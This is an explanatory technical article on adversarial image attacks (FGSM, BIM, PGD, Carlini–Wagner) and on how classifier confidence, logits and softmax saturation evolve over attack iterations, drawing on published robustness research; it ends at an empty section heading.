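# High-confidence misclassification of imperceptibly altered images, and how confidence changes with attack iterations

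## Adversarial images, iterative attacks and classifier confidence

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes and gives a probability for its answer. An adversarial image is a picture deliberately altered, within a stated limit, so that a classifier mislabels it. The alteration is often too small for a person to notice, and the classifier often gives the wrong label a probability close to 100%.

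In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used a photograph of a panda that the network GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They added a faint, carefully computed pattern, and GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. It labelled the pattern alone "nematode" with 8.2% confidence.

The researchers changed each pixel value by 0.007 on GoogLeNet's input scale, which they equate with the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, one brightness level out of 256. (On a scale from 0 to 1, a level would be 1/255, about 0.004, so the network's input scale must have been wider.) According to *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, an article on the data-science site KDnuggets, the attack altered the 32-bit numbers fed to the network but was too small to change the 8-bit picture. The panda's perturbation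 might therefore not survive in an ordinary image file. But Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, rounded their attacked images to whole brightness levels and still made the network Inception v3 misclassify images by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that barely visible changes could make a network mislabel every image they tried. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different images.

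Goodfellow and colleagues also reported average confidence on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They allowed a much larger change than in the panda example, 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. One network mislabelled 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A simpler classifier mislabelled 99.9% of them, but with an average confidence of only 79.3%, so an attack's success rate and the confidence of the resulting mistakes need to be measured separately.

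### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Confidence is the softmax probability of the predicted class, which is the class with the largest logit. The logit gap is the logit of the wrong class minus the logit of the right class. When it is positive, the wrong class has the higher probability. The two probabilities share a denominator, so their ratio depends only on the gap: $p_{\text{wrong}} / p_{\text{right}} = e^{\text{gap}}$.

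Here is the calculation for three classes, with invented logits. In the first row, $e^4 = 54.6$, $e^2 = 7.4$ and $e^1 = 2.7$ sum to 64.7, so the panda's share is 54.6/64.7, or 84.4%.

| Logits (panda, gibbon, nematode) | Logit gap | Panda | Gibbon | Nematode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | −2 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| 3, 3, 1 | 0 | 46.8% | 46.8% | 6.3% |
| 2, 5, 1 | 3 | 4.7% | 93.6% | 1.7% |
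| 1, 11, 1 | 10 | 0.005% | 99.99% | 0.005% |

The gibbon's probability doubles as the gap grows from 0 to 3. The next seven units add about six percentage points, and raising the gibbon's logit by ten more would only turn 99.99% into 99.9999996%. This is called saturation, where the softmax output is so close to one that further logit growth barely changes it. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) prove that on a computer, where decimal precision is limited, the output eventually rounds to exactly one and stays there however much the largest logit increases.

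At lower confidence, a small increase in a logit can change the probabilities a great deal, because softmax uses the exponential function. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute many confident errors that involve no attacker to this sensitivity. Their digit classifier's average confidence on random noise was 91%.

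### Calibration and ranking

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its predictions that are correct. In the example given in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. If $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence, perfect calibration means $\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$ for every $p$ between 0 and 1. The paper found that a 110-layer ResNet, a deep network of the time, had an average confidence well above its accuracy, while a small older network's confidence closely matched its accuracy. But two later families, Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer, combined high accuracy with good calibration in a 2021 comparison cited by *VOLTA* (2026), a paper on training for calibration.

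Calibration is defined over images and labels drawn at random from one distribution, but an attacker does not choose images at random. A perfectly calibrated network could therefore misclassify a hundred adversarial images with 99% confidence in each, provided such images almost never occur in that distribution.

Confidence can also be used to rank cases, and the usual measure of how well it does so is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Hendrycks and Gimpel used confidence to distinguish right from wrong predictions on unaltered digits and measured an AUROC of 0.97, even though the wrong predictions had an average confidence of 86%. Confidence therefore ranked the predictions well despite being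 a poor estimate of the probability that they were correct. This result does not show whether the ranking would hold up under an attack designed to disrupt it.

### What the attacker may change and know

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attack may make. Its meaning depends on how one measures the change $\delta$ between the two images, and Carlini and Wagner describe the three common measures, or norms:

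- $L_0$ counts the altered pixels, however strongly each one changes.
- $L_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean distance, which can stay small when many pixels change slightly.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. Every pixel may move, but none by more than ε.

Most of the attacks below use $L_\infty$. A budget of 8/255 lets each colour value of each pixel change by at most eight brightness levels. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept most of their experiments to 16 levels or fewer because they judged, without testing viewers, that people would see such changes as slight noise, if at all. Carlini and Wagner concede that no norm measures human perception perfectly.

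An untargeted attack succeeds if the network assigns the image to any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to produce one chosen wrong class, which is harder and usually more informative. ImageNet, the large photograph collection used in most of these experiments, has 1,000 classes, and Kurakin and colleagues point out that an untargeted attack there may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. For their targeted attack, they chose the class the network had rated least likely for the original image.

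Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full access to the network's parameters and can compute exactly how each pixel affects each logit. A black-box attacker, without that access, has to query the network or prepare the image on a different one. The US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts attacks on a trained model's inputs this way in its taxonomy. An adaptive attack is designed around a defence that the attacker knows is in place.

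### One step and many steps

The panda came from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which makes a single step of full size:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the attacked one, $y$ the correct class and $\theta$ the network's parameters, which stay fixed. $J$ is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class, so the loss grows as that probability shrinks. For each pixel value, the gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, and the rate at which it would do so. The sign function keeps only the direction, so each pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε.

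Kurakin and colleagues turned this into the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats small steps and computes a fresh gradient before each one:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{n+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{ x_n + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_n, y)) \big\}$$

The step size $\alpha$ was one brightness level in their experiments. Clip keeps each pixel value within ε of the original and between 0 and 255. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, so an ε of 8 levels meant 10 steps and an ε of 16 meant 20. This is enough for a pixel to change by the full ε. The loss usually ends higher than after one large step because the gradient is recomputed for the current image at each step. For a targeted attack, they replace $y$ with the chosen class and subtract the step instead of adding it, which directly raises the chosen class's probability.

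Projected gradient descent (PGD) has almost the same rule. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it reads:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big( x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)) \big)$$

$L$ is again the loss, $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and the projection $\Pi$ returns the image to the nearest point within that set around $x$. For an $L_\infty$ budget, projecting is the same as clipping. In practice, Mądry and colleagues' attack differs from BIM in that it starts each run at a random point inside the budget, rather than at the original image, and is repeated from many such points.

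They also put attack and defence into one formula, $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\,[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)]$. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images with their correct labels. The success of this training is usually measured by robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under a stated attack.

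### The smallest change, and the lead κ

FGSM, BIM and PGD raise the loss as far as they can within a fixed perturbation budget. Szegedy and colleagues had instead set out to find the smallest perturbation that makes the network output a chosen label. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of attack methods, makes the same distinction between fixed-budget attacks, which maximise confidence in a wrong class, and minimum-norm attacks, which look for the closest adversarial image.

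The classifier's confidence in an adversarial image depends largely on which problem the attack solves. A minimum-norm attack is designed to find the smallest change that flips the label, so it ends close to a tie between classes, as in the second row of the table above, where the top probability is below 50%. A fixed-budget attack uses the rest of its perturbation budget to widen the gap after the label flips. Low confidence on some adversarial images may therefore reflect only the attack's stopping rule.

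Carlini and Wagner made that stopping rule adjustable. For a target class $t$ they minimise

$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big( \max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa \Big)$$

subject to every pixel staying in its valid range. (In the $L_2$ version the distance is squared.) $Z(x')_i$ is the logit of class $i$. The first term keeps the perturbation small, and the constant $c$, which they find by repeated search, sets how much weight the misclassification gets against it. The function $f$ falls as the target's logit overtakes the strongest rival's, and it stops falling once the lead reaches κ. From there on only the size of the perturbation is left to reduce.

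κ is the logit lead the attacker requires. At κ = 0 a tie is enough, and the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) warns that any further slight disturbance may undo such a result. A larger κ guarantees a minimum confidence. If the target's logit exceeds every other logit by at least κ, the target's probability is at least $1/(1 + (K-1)e^{-\kappa})$. With κ = 10, that is 99.96% for ten classes and 95.7% for a thousand. The untargeted form in *CAAD 2018* (2018) replaces the inner difference with the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. The same paper notes that a high κ often requires a larger perturbation, but the resulting image fools other models more often.

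Carlini and Wagner wrote $f$ in logits because the softmax output is almost flat near an image that the network already classifies with high confidence, so an attack that follows probabilities has almost no gradient to use. For one probability-based objective, they measured an average gradient of about one millionth at the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial image.

### Three probabilities that are easy to confuse

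Papers that plot "confidence" against the number of attack steps do not always mean the same quantity. They may mean the probability of the true class, of the wrong class the attacker chose, or of the top class, which is the meaning used here. In the table above, the panda's probability falls throughout and the gibbon's rises throughout. The top class's probability starts at 84.4%, drops to 46.8% when the two classes tie, and then rises to 99.99% with the gibbon as the top class.

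When there are many classes, an untargeted attack may push the true class's probability to nearly zero while several wrong classes split the remainder, so that none of them has a high probability. Ozbulak and colleagues deliberately produced such a case by raising the logits of two wrong classes together. The top class's probability stayed at about 0.6 even as the logits kept growing and the images fooled a second network more and more often. This shows that softmax probabilities can stay level as an attack gets stronger, but the experiment set no limit on how visible the changes were, so it doesn't show whether imperceptible changes can have the same effect.

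BIM and PGD increase a loss that depends only on the true class's probability. Between the last two rows of the table, this loss rises from 3.1 to 10.0, while confidence in the wrong class rises only from 93.6% to 99.99%.

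## Theory of why confidence in the wrong class rises with each step

Changing one colour value of one pixel by two brightness levels hardly affects a classifier's output. An iterative attack changes nearly all of the values at once, each in the direction that favours the wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues explained the combined effect by linearity. In a linear score, many tiny contributions with the same sign add up to a large one.

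### How small changes add up

Suppose a classifier computes a score $w^\top x = \sum_i w_i x_i$ from $n$ inputs. (A colour image has three inputs per pixel.) An attacker who may change each input by at most ε raises the score most by moving every input the full distance in the direction of its weight's sign, so that $\delta_i = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(w_i)$. The score then rises by

$$w^\top \delta = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

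where $m$ is the mean absolute weight. No input moves by more than ε, however many there are, but the change in the score grows with their number. It grows in proportion to $n$ only if $m$ stays the same. If larger images go with smaller weights, it grows more slowly.

Random noise of the same strength changes the score far less because its contributions mostly cancel. If every weight has size $m$ and each input moves up or down by ε at random, the score typically changes by about $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$. A 224 by 224 color image has 150,528 inputs, so the attack changes the score about 388 times as much as random noise does.

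For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the most damaging change within a per-pixel limit is to move every pixel by the full limit in the direction that favors the wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. With more classes, this method applies to one pair at a time, since a single perturbation usually cannot align with the weights of every class.

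### A worked example

If $w$ is the wrong class's weights minus the right class's, the score is the logit gap between them. With $n$ = 150,528, ε = 2/255 and an illustrative $m$ of 0.01, the whole budget moves the gap by εmn = 11.8. If the gap starts at −4 and the attack takes six equal steps, each step adds about 1.97.

| Step | Logit gap | Probability of the wrong class | Gain in this step (percentage points) |
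|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.00 | 0.02 | |
| 1 | −2.03 | 0.12 | 9.8 |
| 2 | −0.06 | 0.48 | 36.8 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 0.87 | 38.6 |
| 4 | 3.87 | 0.98 | 10.9 |
| 5 | 5.84 | 0.997 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 7.81 | 0.9996 | 0.2 |

The gap rises in a straight line and the probability in an S-shape. With two classes, the wrong class's probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-g})$, where $g$ is the gap, and its slope is

$$\frac{dp}{dg} = p(1-p).$$

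The slope of the wrong class's probability against the logit difference peaks at 1/4 when the two classes tie, and approaches zero as the probability nears 0 or 1. Each step multiplies the odds of the wrong class by the same factor, about 7.2. This raises a probability of 0.5 to about 0.88, but a probability of 0.98 only to about 0.997.

The label flips during the third step, so confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.52 before it climbs to 0.9996.

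A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so a single FGSM step of size ε would produce the same final image as these six steps. The linear argument therefore explains the shape of the curve, but not why iterative attacks outperform single-step ones. That advantage comes from the nonlinearity of real networks.

### Where deep networks leave the straight line

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that neural networks are "too linear" to resist such perturbations, because their designers favour nearly linear components, which are easier to train. The most common is the ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one unchanged. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) explain in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions,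 and that inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

The εmn formula is therefore exact while the image stays in one linear region. There, a step of size α along the signs of the gap's gradient raises the gap by α times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which corresponds to $mn$. When the image crosses into another region, the weights change, so the next step may raise the gap by more or less than the last, and the best direction for some pixels may reverse. BIM and PGD can adjust to these reversals because they recompute the gradient at each step, while FGSM makes the whole allowed change in the directions that were best at the start.

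The logit gap also stops growing linearly when the perturbation reaches its budget, ε. In the worked example, every input has moved by the full ε after six steps, so clipping would cancel a seventh step and the gap would stay at 7.8. In a deep network, a pixel at the limit can still move back inward if its gradient changes sign, so the gap may keep rising slowly for longer. A plot of confidence flattens in the same way whether the budget is exhausted or the softmax has saturated. A plot of the logit gap distinguishes the two, because the gap keeps rising under saturation but levels off when the budget is exhausted.

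A fixed step size can also be too long near a peak of the loss, so that one step carries the image past the peak and the next may carry it back. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, count the fixed step among the main weaknesses of PGD. They report that the loss levels off after a few iterations except with extremely small steps, which don't lead to better results. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε. It halves them when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best loss has stopped improving, and then restarts from the best image so far. Their plots don't show any oscillation because they track the best loss reached up to each iteration, which can never fall.

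In an untargeted attack, one wrong class may also overtake another. Suppose the right class's logit stays at 0 while wrong class A's goes from 4 to 5 to 6 and wrong class B's goes from 2 to 5 to 8. With no other classes, confidence in the top class goes from 0.87 (A) to 0.50 (a tie) to 0.88 (B), while the right class's probability falls from 1.6% to 0.3% to 0.03%. Confidence may therefore dip partway through an attack that is progressing steadily.

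### Attacks that stop at the boundary

The linear formula also gives the price of confidence. If the gap starts at $g_0$, which is negative, and the attacker wants the wrong class to lead by κ, the smallest sufficient perturbation is

$$\varepsilon(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa - g_0}{mn}.$$

In the worked example, the two classes tie at 50% each when ε = 4/1,505, or about 0.7 of a brightness level. An attack designed to find the smallest change stops there. Giving the wrong class a lead of 10, or a probability of 99.995%, requires a change of about 2.4 brightness levels, three and a half times as much.

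Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, apply the same explanation to targeted attacks that continue after the image is misclassified. A linear classifier separates the classes with a straight line, and each further step moves the image farther past that line, which raises confidence in the wrong class. Whether that confidence ends up at 51% or 99.99% may therefore depend on a difference in perturbation that viewers would not see.

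### The gradient behind each step

An attack that uses the cross-entropy loss does not follow the logit gap directly. Written in logits, the loss is

$$J = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to the logit $z_k$ is $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_k$. The term $-z_y$ contributes −1 for the correct class and nothing for the others, so

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y].$$

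This is the list of probabilities minus the "one-hot" label, a list with a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. The chain rule carries it back to the pixels. Because the wrong classes' probabilities sum to $1-p_y$, the result simplifies to

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k \, \nabla_x (z_k - z_y).$$

Each wrong class influences the next change to the image in proportion to its current probability. The most probable wrong class therefore has the most influence, which tends to extend its lead over the others.

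With two classes, the gradient has only one term, $(1-p_y)\nabla_x g$. It points in the same direction as the gradient of the logit gap $g$ and is scaled by the wrong class's probability, $1-p_y$. An untargeted attack on a confident network therefore starts with a small gradient. In the worked example, the factor rises from 0.02 at the start to 0.9996 at the end. A targeted attack lowers $-\log p_t$ for its chosen class $t$, and its factor, $1-p_t$, falls from 0.98 to 0.0004 as the attack succeeds.

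An attack whose steps were proportional to the gradient would move slowly through these phases. FGSM, BIM and PGD use only the sign of each gradient component, which does not change when the gradient is multiplied by a positive factor. A pixel therefore moves by the full step whether the factor is 0.9 or one billionth, until the computer rounds its gradient to exactly zero. Zero has no sign, so the pixel then stops moving.

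Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, work out where the rounding sets in. Their subject is how networks train, but an attack uses the same formula. Standard software computes the top class's probability as $1/(1+e^{-M})$, where $M$ is that class's lead over all the others combined:

$$M = z_{\text{top}} - \log \sum_{j \neq \text{top}} e^{z_j}$$

In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $1 + e^{-M}$ rounds to 1 once $M$ exceeds about 16.6, so the top probability becomes exactly one. If the top class is also the class in the loss, its gradient entry, the probability minus one, becomes exactly zero. The entries of the other classes stay nonzero until $M$ is near 88, because floating-point numbers are spaced much more finely near zero than near one. An untargeted attack on a network that starts with a lead between these values therefore still has a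 gradient for raising the wrong logits, but none for lowering the right one.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, study the consequences for attacks, before and after success and with and without a target. They compare the rounding error with the size of the gradient term that matters most. In an untargeted attack that has not yet succeeded, this term is

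$$(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x(z_{\text{second}} - z_y)$$

where $z_{\text{second}}$ is the runner-up's logit. The smaller the term, the larger the error relative to it, and when the term rounds to zero the error is 100%. An attack can fail for this reason while adversarial images exist well within its budget, and some defences seemed to work only because of it. Carlini and Wagner's logit-based $f$ avoids the factor $1-p_y$ altogether.

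### What rounding and a second class can hide

The first of two lemmas by Ozbulak and colleagues (2018) covers the rounding of the top probability to exactly one, which happens once that probability exceeds $1-\delta$, where δ is the smallest positive number the computer can represent. By Barron and colleagues' figures, this takes a gap of about 17 for two classes in 32-bit arithmetic. If the top class leads 999 equal rivals, as it could on ImageNet, the gap to each has to be about 23.5. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, a two-class gap of about 5.5 is enough, so the network in the worked example would output a probability of exactly one after the fifth step.

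To illustrate the lemma, Ozbulak and colleagues altered a photograph of an arctic fox until a ResNet-50 network labelled it "radio" with a confidence of 1. As they continued altering it, the top logit rose to about 100, 500 and then 4,000, while the confidence stayed at 1. No image in ImageNet's validation set produced a logit above about 52 in that network. The researchers set no limit on how visible the changes could be, so these logits are little evidence of what an imperceptible change can reach.

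The lemma's proof uses the same δ near zero and near one, and therefore sets the other probabilities to zero. As Barron and colleagues describe, 32-bit floating-point numbers are spaced more closely near zero, so the right class's probability can keep shrinking long after the wrong class's has rounded to one. A logarithmic plot of the right class's probability would still show the gap widening.

The second lemma is that raising the top logit does not raise confidence if another class with a non-zero probability rises by more. This is true when the remaining classes have negligible probability, because confidence then depends only on the gap between the top two logits. A gap of 0.4 gives a confidence of about 0.6 whether the logits are near 20 or near 2,000.

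As worded, though, the lemma is too broad. With 1,000 classes, one logit at 1 and the rest at 0, raising the top logit by 5 and one of the others by 5.5 meets the lemma's conditions. Yet the top class's probability rises from 0.3% to 25%, because probability shifts from the other 998 classes to these two. Low confidence can therefore accompany very high logits, but only after the attack has made the other classes' probabilities negligible.

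### Temperature

The height of a confidence score also depends on a choice that has nothing to do with the image. One can divide all logits by a positive number $T$, called the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Dividing the logits by a positive temperature $T$ preserves their order, so every image keeps its label, but the gap becomes $g/T$. In the worked example, the same attacked image, with the same wrong label and a final gap of 7.8, gets a confidence of 0.9996 at $T=1$, 0.98 at $T=2$, 0.88 at $T=4$ and 0.69 at $T=10$. Guo and colleagues use this adjustment to calibrate networks, choosing the temperature that makes confidence agree best with accuracy on ordinary images.

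The temperature also changes the shape of the curve. At $T=4$ the wrong class's probability in the worked example runs 0.27, 0.38, 0.50, 0.62, 0.72, 0.81, 0.88, which is almost a straight line with no plateau. It still passes one half at the same point in the attack. The scale of the network's logits therefore affects how many steps an attack needs to reach 99% but not, at least in exact arithmetic, how many it needs to flip the label.

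On a computer, the scale of the logits can also affect the attack. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) points out that multiplying the logits by a large enough constant leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged but makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish on correctly classified images, so PGD gets stuck. Its proposed attack uses gradients of logit differences and is unaffected by the scale. Yu and colleagues use rescaling to help the attacker, choosing a new scale before every step to keep the rounding error relatively small.

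### Fragile features as a rival explanation

The εmn argument takes the weights as given, so it does not explain why training produces weights whose effects add up so strongly for changes people don't notice, or why separately trained networks often misclassify the same altered images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, also object that local linearity does not fit all the evidence, because some adversarial images lie where the linear approximation fails and less linear classifiers have not proved more robust.

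They look for the cause in the data. In their framework a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. For two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \ge \rho$ for some positive ρ. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

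for some positive γ, where $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed perturbations. Useful features that fail this test help on ordinary images, and an attacker can reverse them. Training for accuracy alone gives a network no reason to avoid them.

The main experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations carry such features. Ilyas and colleagues took the training images of CIFAR-10, which are small photographs in ten classes. They used 100 steps of PGD with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 to alter each image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to some other class $t$, then labelled the image $t$. To a person, the resulting images look mislabelled. They trained new networks on these images and tested them on unaltered images with correct labels.

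| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet (9 broad classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, $t$ chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, $t$ fixed for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The lowest row is the strictest test because every altered image of one class received the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible content would have given wrong answers. Anything the network learned about the correct classes must therefore have come from the perturbations. Computing the perturbations on an adversarially trained network instead reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 25.2% with random labels and 5.8% with fixed ones.

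In a simplified model with two bell-shaped distributions, accurate classification leads to weights that make the classifier sensitive to small changes. Suppose one feature averages +1 in class A and −1 in class B, with a standard deviation of 1, and another averages +0.01 and −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The two are equally informative, and from either one alone, a typical member of class A has an 88% probability of belonging to A. But an ideal classifier, which is perfectly calibrated on the original distribution, has to give the fainter feature 100 times the weight. Lowering that feature by 0.02 turns the 88% into 12%, while the same change to the other feature leaves it at about 88%.

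The feature account therefore mostly complements the linear one. It offers a reason for such weights, and the linear argument shows how their effects add up. The accounts differ on whether adversarial images exploit a property of the data or a quirk of networks, and the experiment doesn't settle that for every case. Ilyas and colleagues concede that other causes may exist, citing Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial images from which a new network cannot learn to classify. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the claim that non-robust features are useful at all.

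### Confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues prove a broader result, which concerns almost any input $x$ multiplied by an ever larger number α. A ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, and each is convex, so the ray from the origin through $x$ eventually enters one region and stays there. From that point, every logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless two classes have identical weights in that region, one logit almost always exceeds all the others by a margin that grows without limit, and its softmax probability tends to one. Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ does not prevent this, because the margin still grows without limit.

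Some classifiers behave differently. Hein and colleagues also prove that a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near stored examples, assigns nearly equal probabilities to all classes when an input is far enough from its training data.

The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without bound, but pixel values have a fixed range. In a test on random noise, ordinary networks reached 99.9% confidence at a median scaling factor of 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10, mostly outside the valid pixel range. After the researchers forced the scaled images back into that range, the networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of them. However, these noise images are far from any photograph, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a minimum change in confidence within a few brightness levels of a photograph. For small perturbations, the relevant quantity is still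 the local gradient, which has to be measured for each network.

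## Step-by-step measurements on ordinary classifiers

Early measurements of confidence under attack cover a single step. In the MNIST experiments mentioned earlier, Goodfellow and colleagues measured an average confidence of 79.3% for a shallow softmax classifier and 97.6% for a maxout network. (A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its input.) They also attacked a convolutional maxout network on CIFAR-10 with one FGSM step at ε = 0.1. The network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images and assigned its incorrect labels an average probability of 96.6%.

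All three averages refer to confidence in the wrong label, and they appear to cover only images the networks misclassified. The MNIST budget of 0.25 is about 64 brightness levels out of 255, which is plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues justify it by noting that people can still read the digits easily. The MNIST figures are therefore evidence of confident mistakes on legible images, but not on imperceptibly altered ones. The CIFAR-10 budget is harder to judge because it applies to preprocessed values, which don't translate directly into brightness levels. It is a fifth of those values' standard deviation, which is roughly 0.5.

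Goodfellow and colleagues also trained two maxout networks on digits with random noise added, to see whether this would help. It barely helped, as the networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the attacked digits, with average confidences of 97.3% and 97.8%.

An average confidence of 79.3% could come from many mistakes near 79%, or from a mix of some near 100% and others much lower. A single-step attack gives only the final confidence, so it can't show when that confidence arose.

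### Confidence and logits over 100 steps

Ozbulak and colleagues measured the curve most directly in a 2019 paper. They made 1,000 targeted adversarial images for ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, using two white-box attacks of 100 steps each: BIM, and the $L_2$ version of Carlini and Wagner's attack with κ = 40. After every step they recorded the highest logit and its softmax output, which is what confidence means here, and plotted the mean of each with a confidence interval.

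Under both attacks, mean confidence reached about 100% within a few steps and stayed there. The mean top logit kept rising throughout.

Confidence rose sooner under BIM, but Carlini and Wagner's attack reached higher logits. Ozbulak and colleagues attribute BIM's lower logits to its use of the gradient's sign, which discards differences in gradient size between pixels. They attribute the slower rise in confidence under Carlini and Wagner's attack to its more extensive search and its use of more than one class, since its loss compares the target with the strongest rival. The slower rise may also reflect the attack's formula, which penalises the size of the perturbation. BIM has no such penalty and moves nearly every pixel by a full step from the start, until the perturbation reaches its size limit.

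The second attack's design partly determined the height of the plateau. With κ = 40 and 1,000 classes, a fully successful attack guarantees the target class a probability within about $4 \times 10^{-15}$ of one, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly one. How early the curve flattens is therefore more informative than its height.

Ozbulak and colleagues don't state BIM's budget, ε. They write that they perturbed the image "one pixel at a time", which probably means one brightness level per step, as in the original version of BIM. If so, two or three steps change each colour value by at most two or three levels, far below the 16-level limit in most of Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, and the rapid rise in confidence would need only a very small change. But 100 such steps could change a value by up to 100 levels unless ε prevented it, so the logits late in the curve may belong to visibly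 altered images.

A rising top logit under flat confidence suggests that the logit gap is widening but doesn't prove it, because the other logits may be rising too. If an attack raised all 1,000 logits by ten, the gap and the softmax output would stay the same.

Ozbulak and colleagues also compared how high an attack can push the logits on different datasets. For ten classes in each dataset, they made 500 adversarial images per class and kept the highest logit. This maximum was 7 times as high on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST, and 200 times as high on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images have 3.9 and 192 times as many inputs as MNIST images. The linear argument predicts growth of this kind if the weights stay the same size. But the researchers used a different network for each dataset, and the scale of logits varies between networks, so the near match for ImageNet may be a coincidence.

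### The extreme logits of 2018

In their 2018 paper, Ozbulak and colleagues altered an image of an arctic fox so that a classifier labeled it "radio" with a logit of about 4,000 (see the theory section). No genuine image had a "radio" logit above about 23, so the altered image's logit was more than 170 times as high as that of any real radio.

The attack had no perturbation budget, so such logits are not evidence about imperceptible changes. For speed, the researchers added a multiple of the target logit's gradient at each step, rather than the gradient's sign. They write that a penalty on distance would make the changes subtler without changing the logits or softmax outputs, but they report no test of this. The claim about the logits is hard to believe, because a fixed budget limits how far the gap between logits can move.

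A larger experiment in the paper used 2,500 images that AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 all classified correctly. The researchers attacked each network for more than 500 steps and again found that confidence jumped to 100% almost immediately. But before averaging, they removed the 200 to 500 images in each comparison that had not fooled a second network by the end, and they plotted the results against the share of images that fooled the second network rather than the step number. The curves therefore describe the more successful attacks and don't show how many steps the jump took.

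### Loss within a fixed budget

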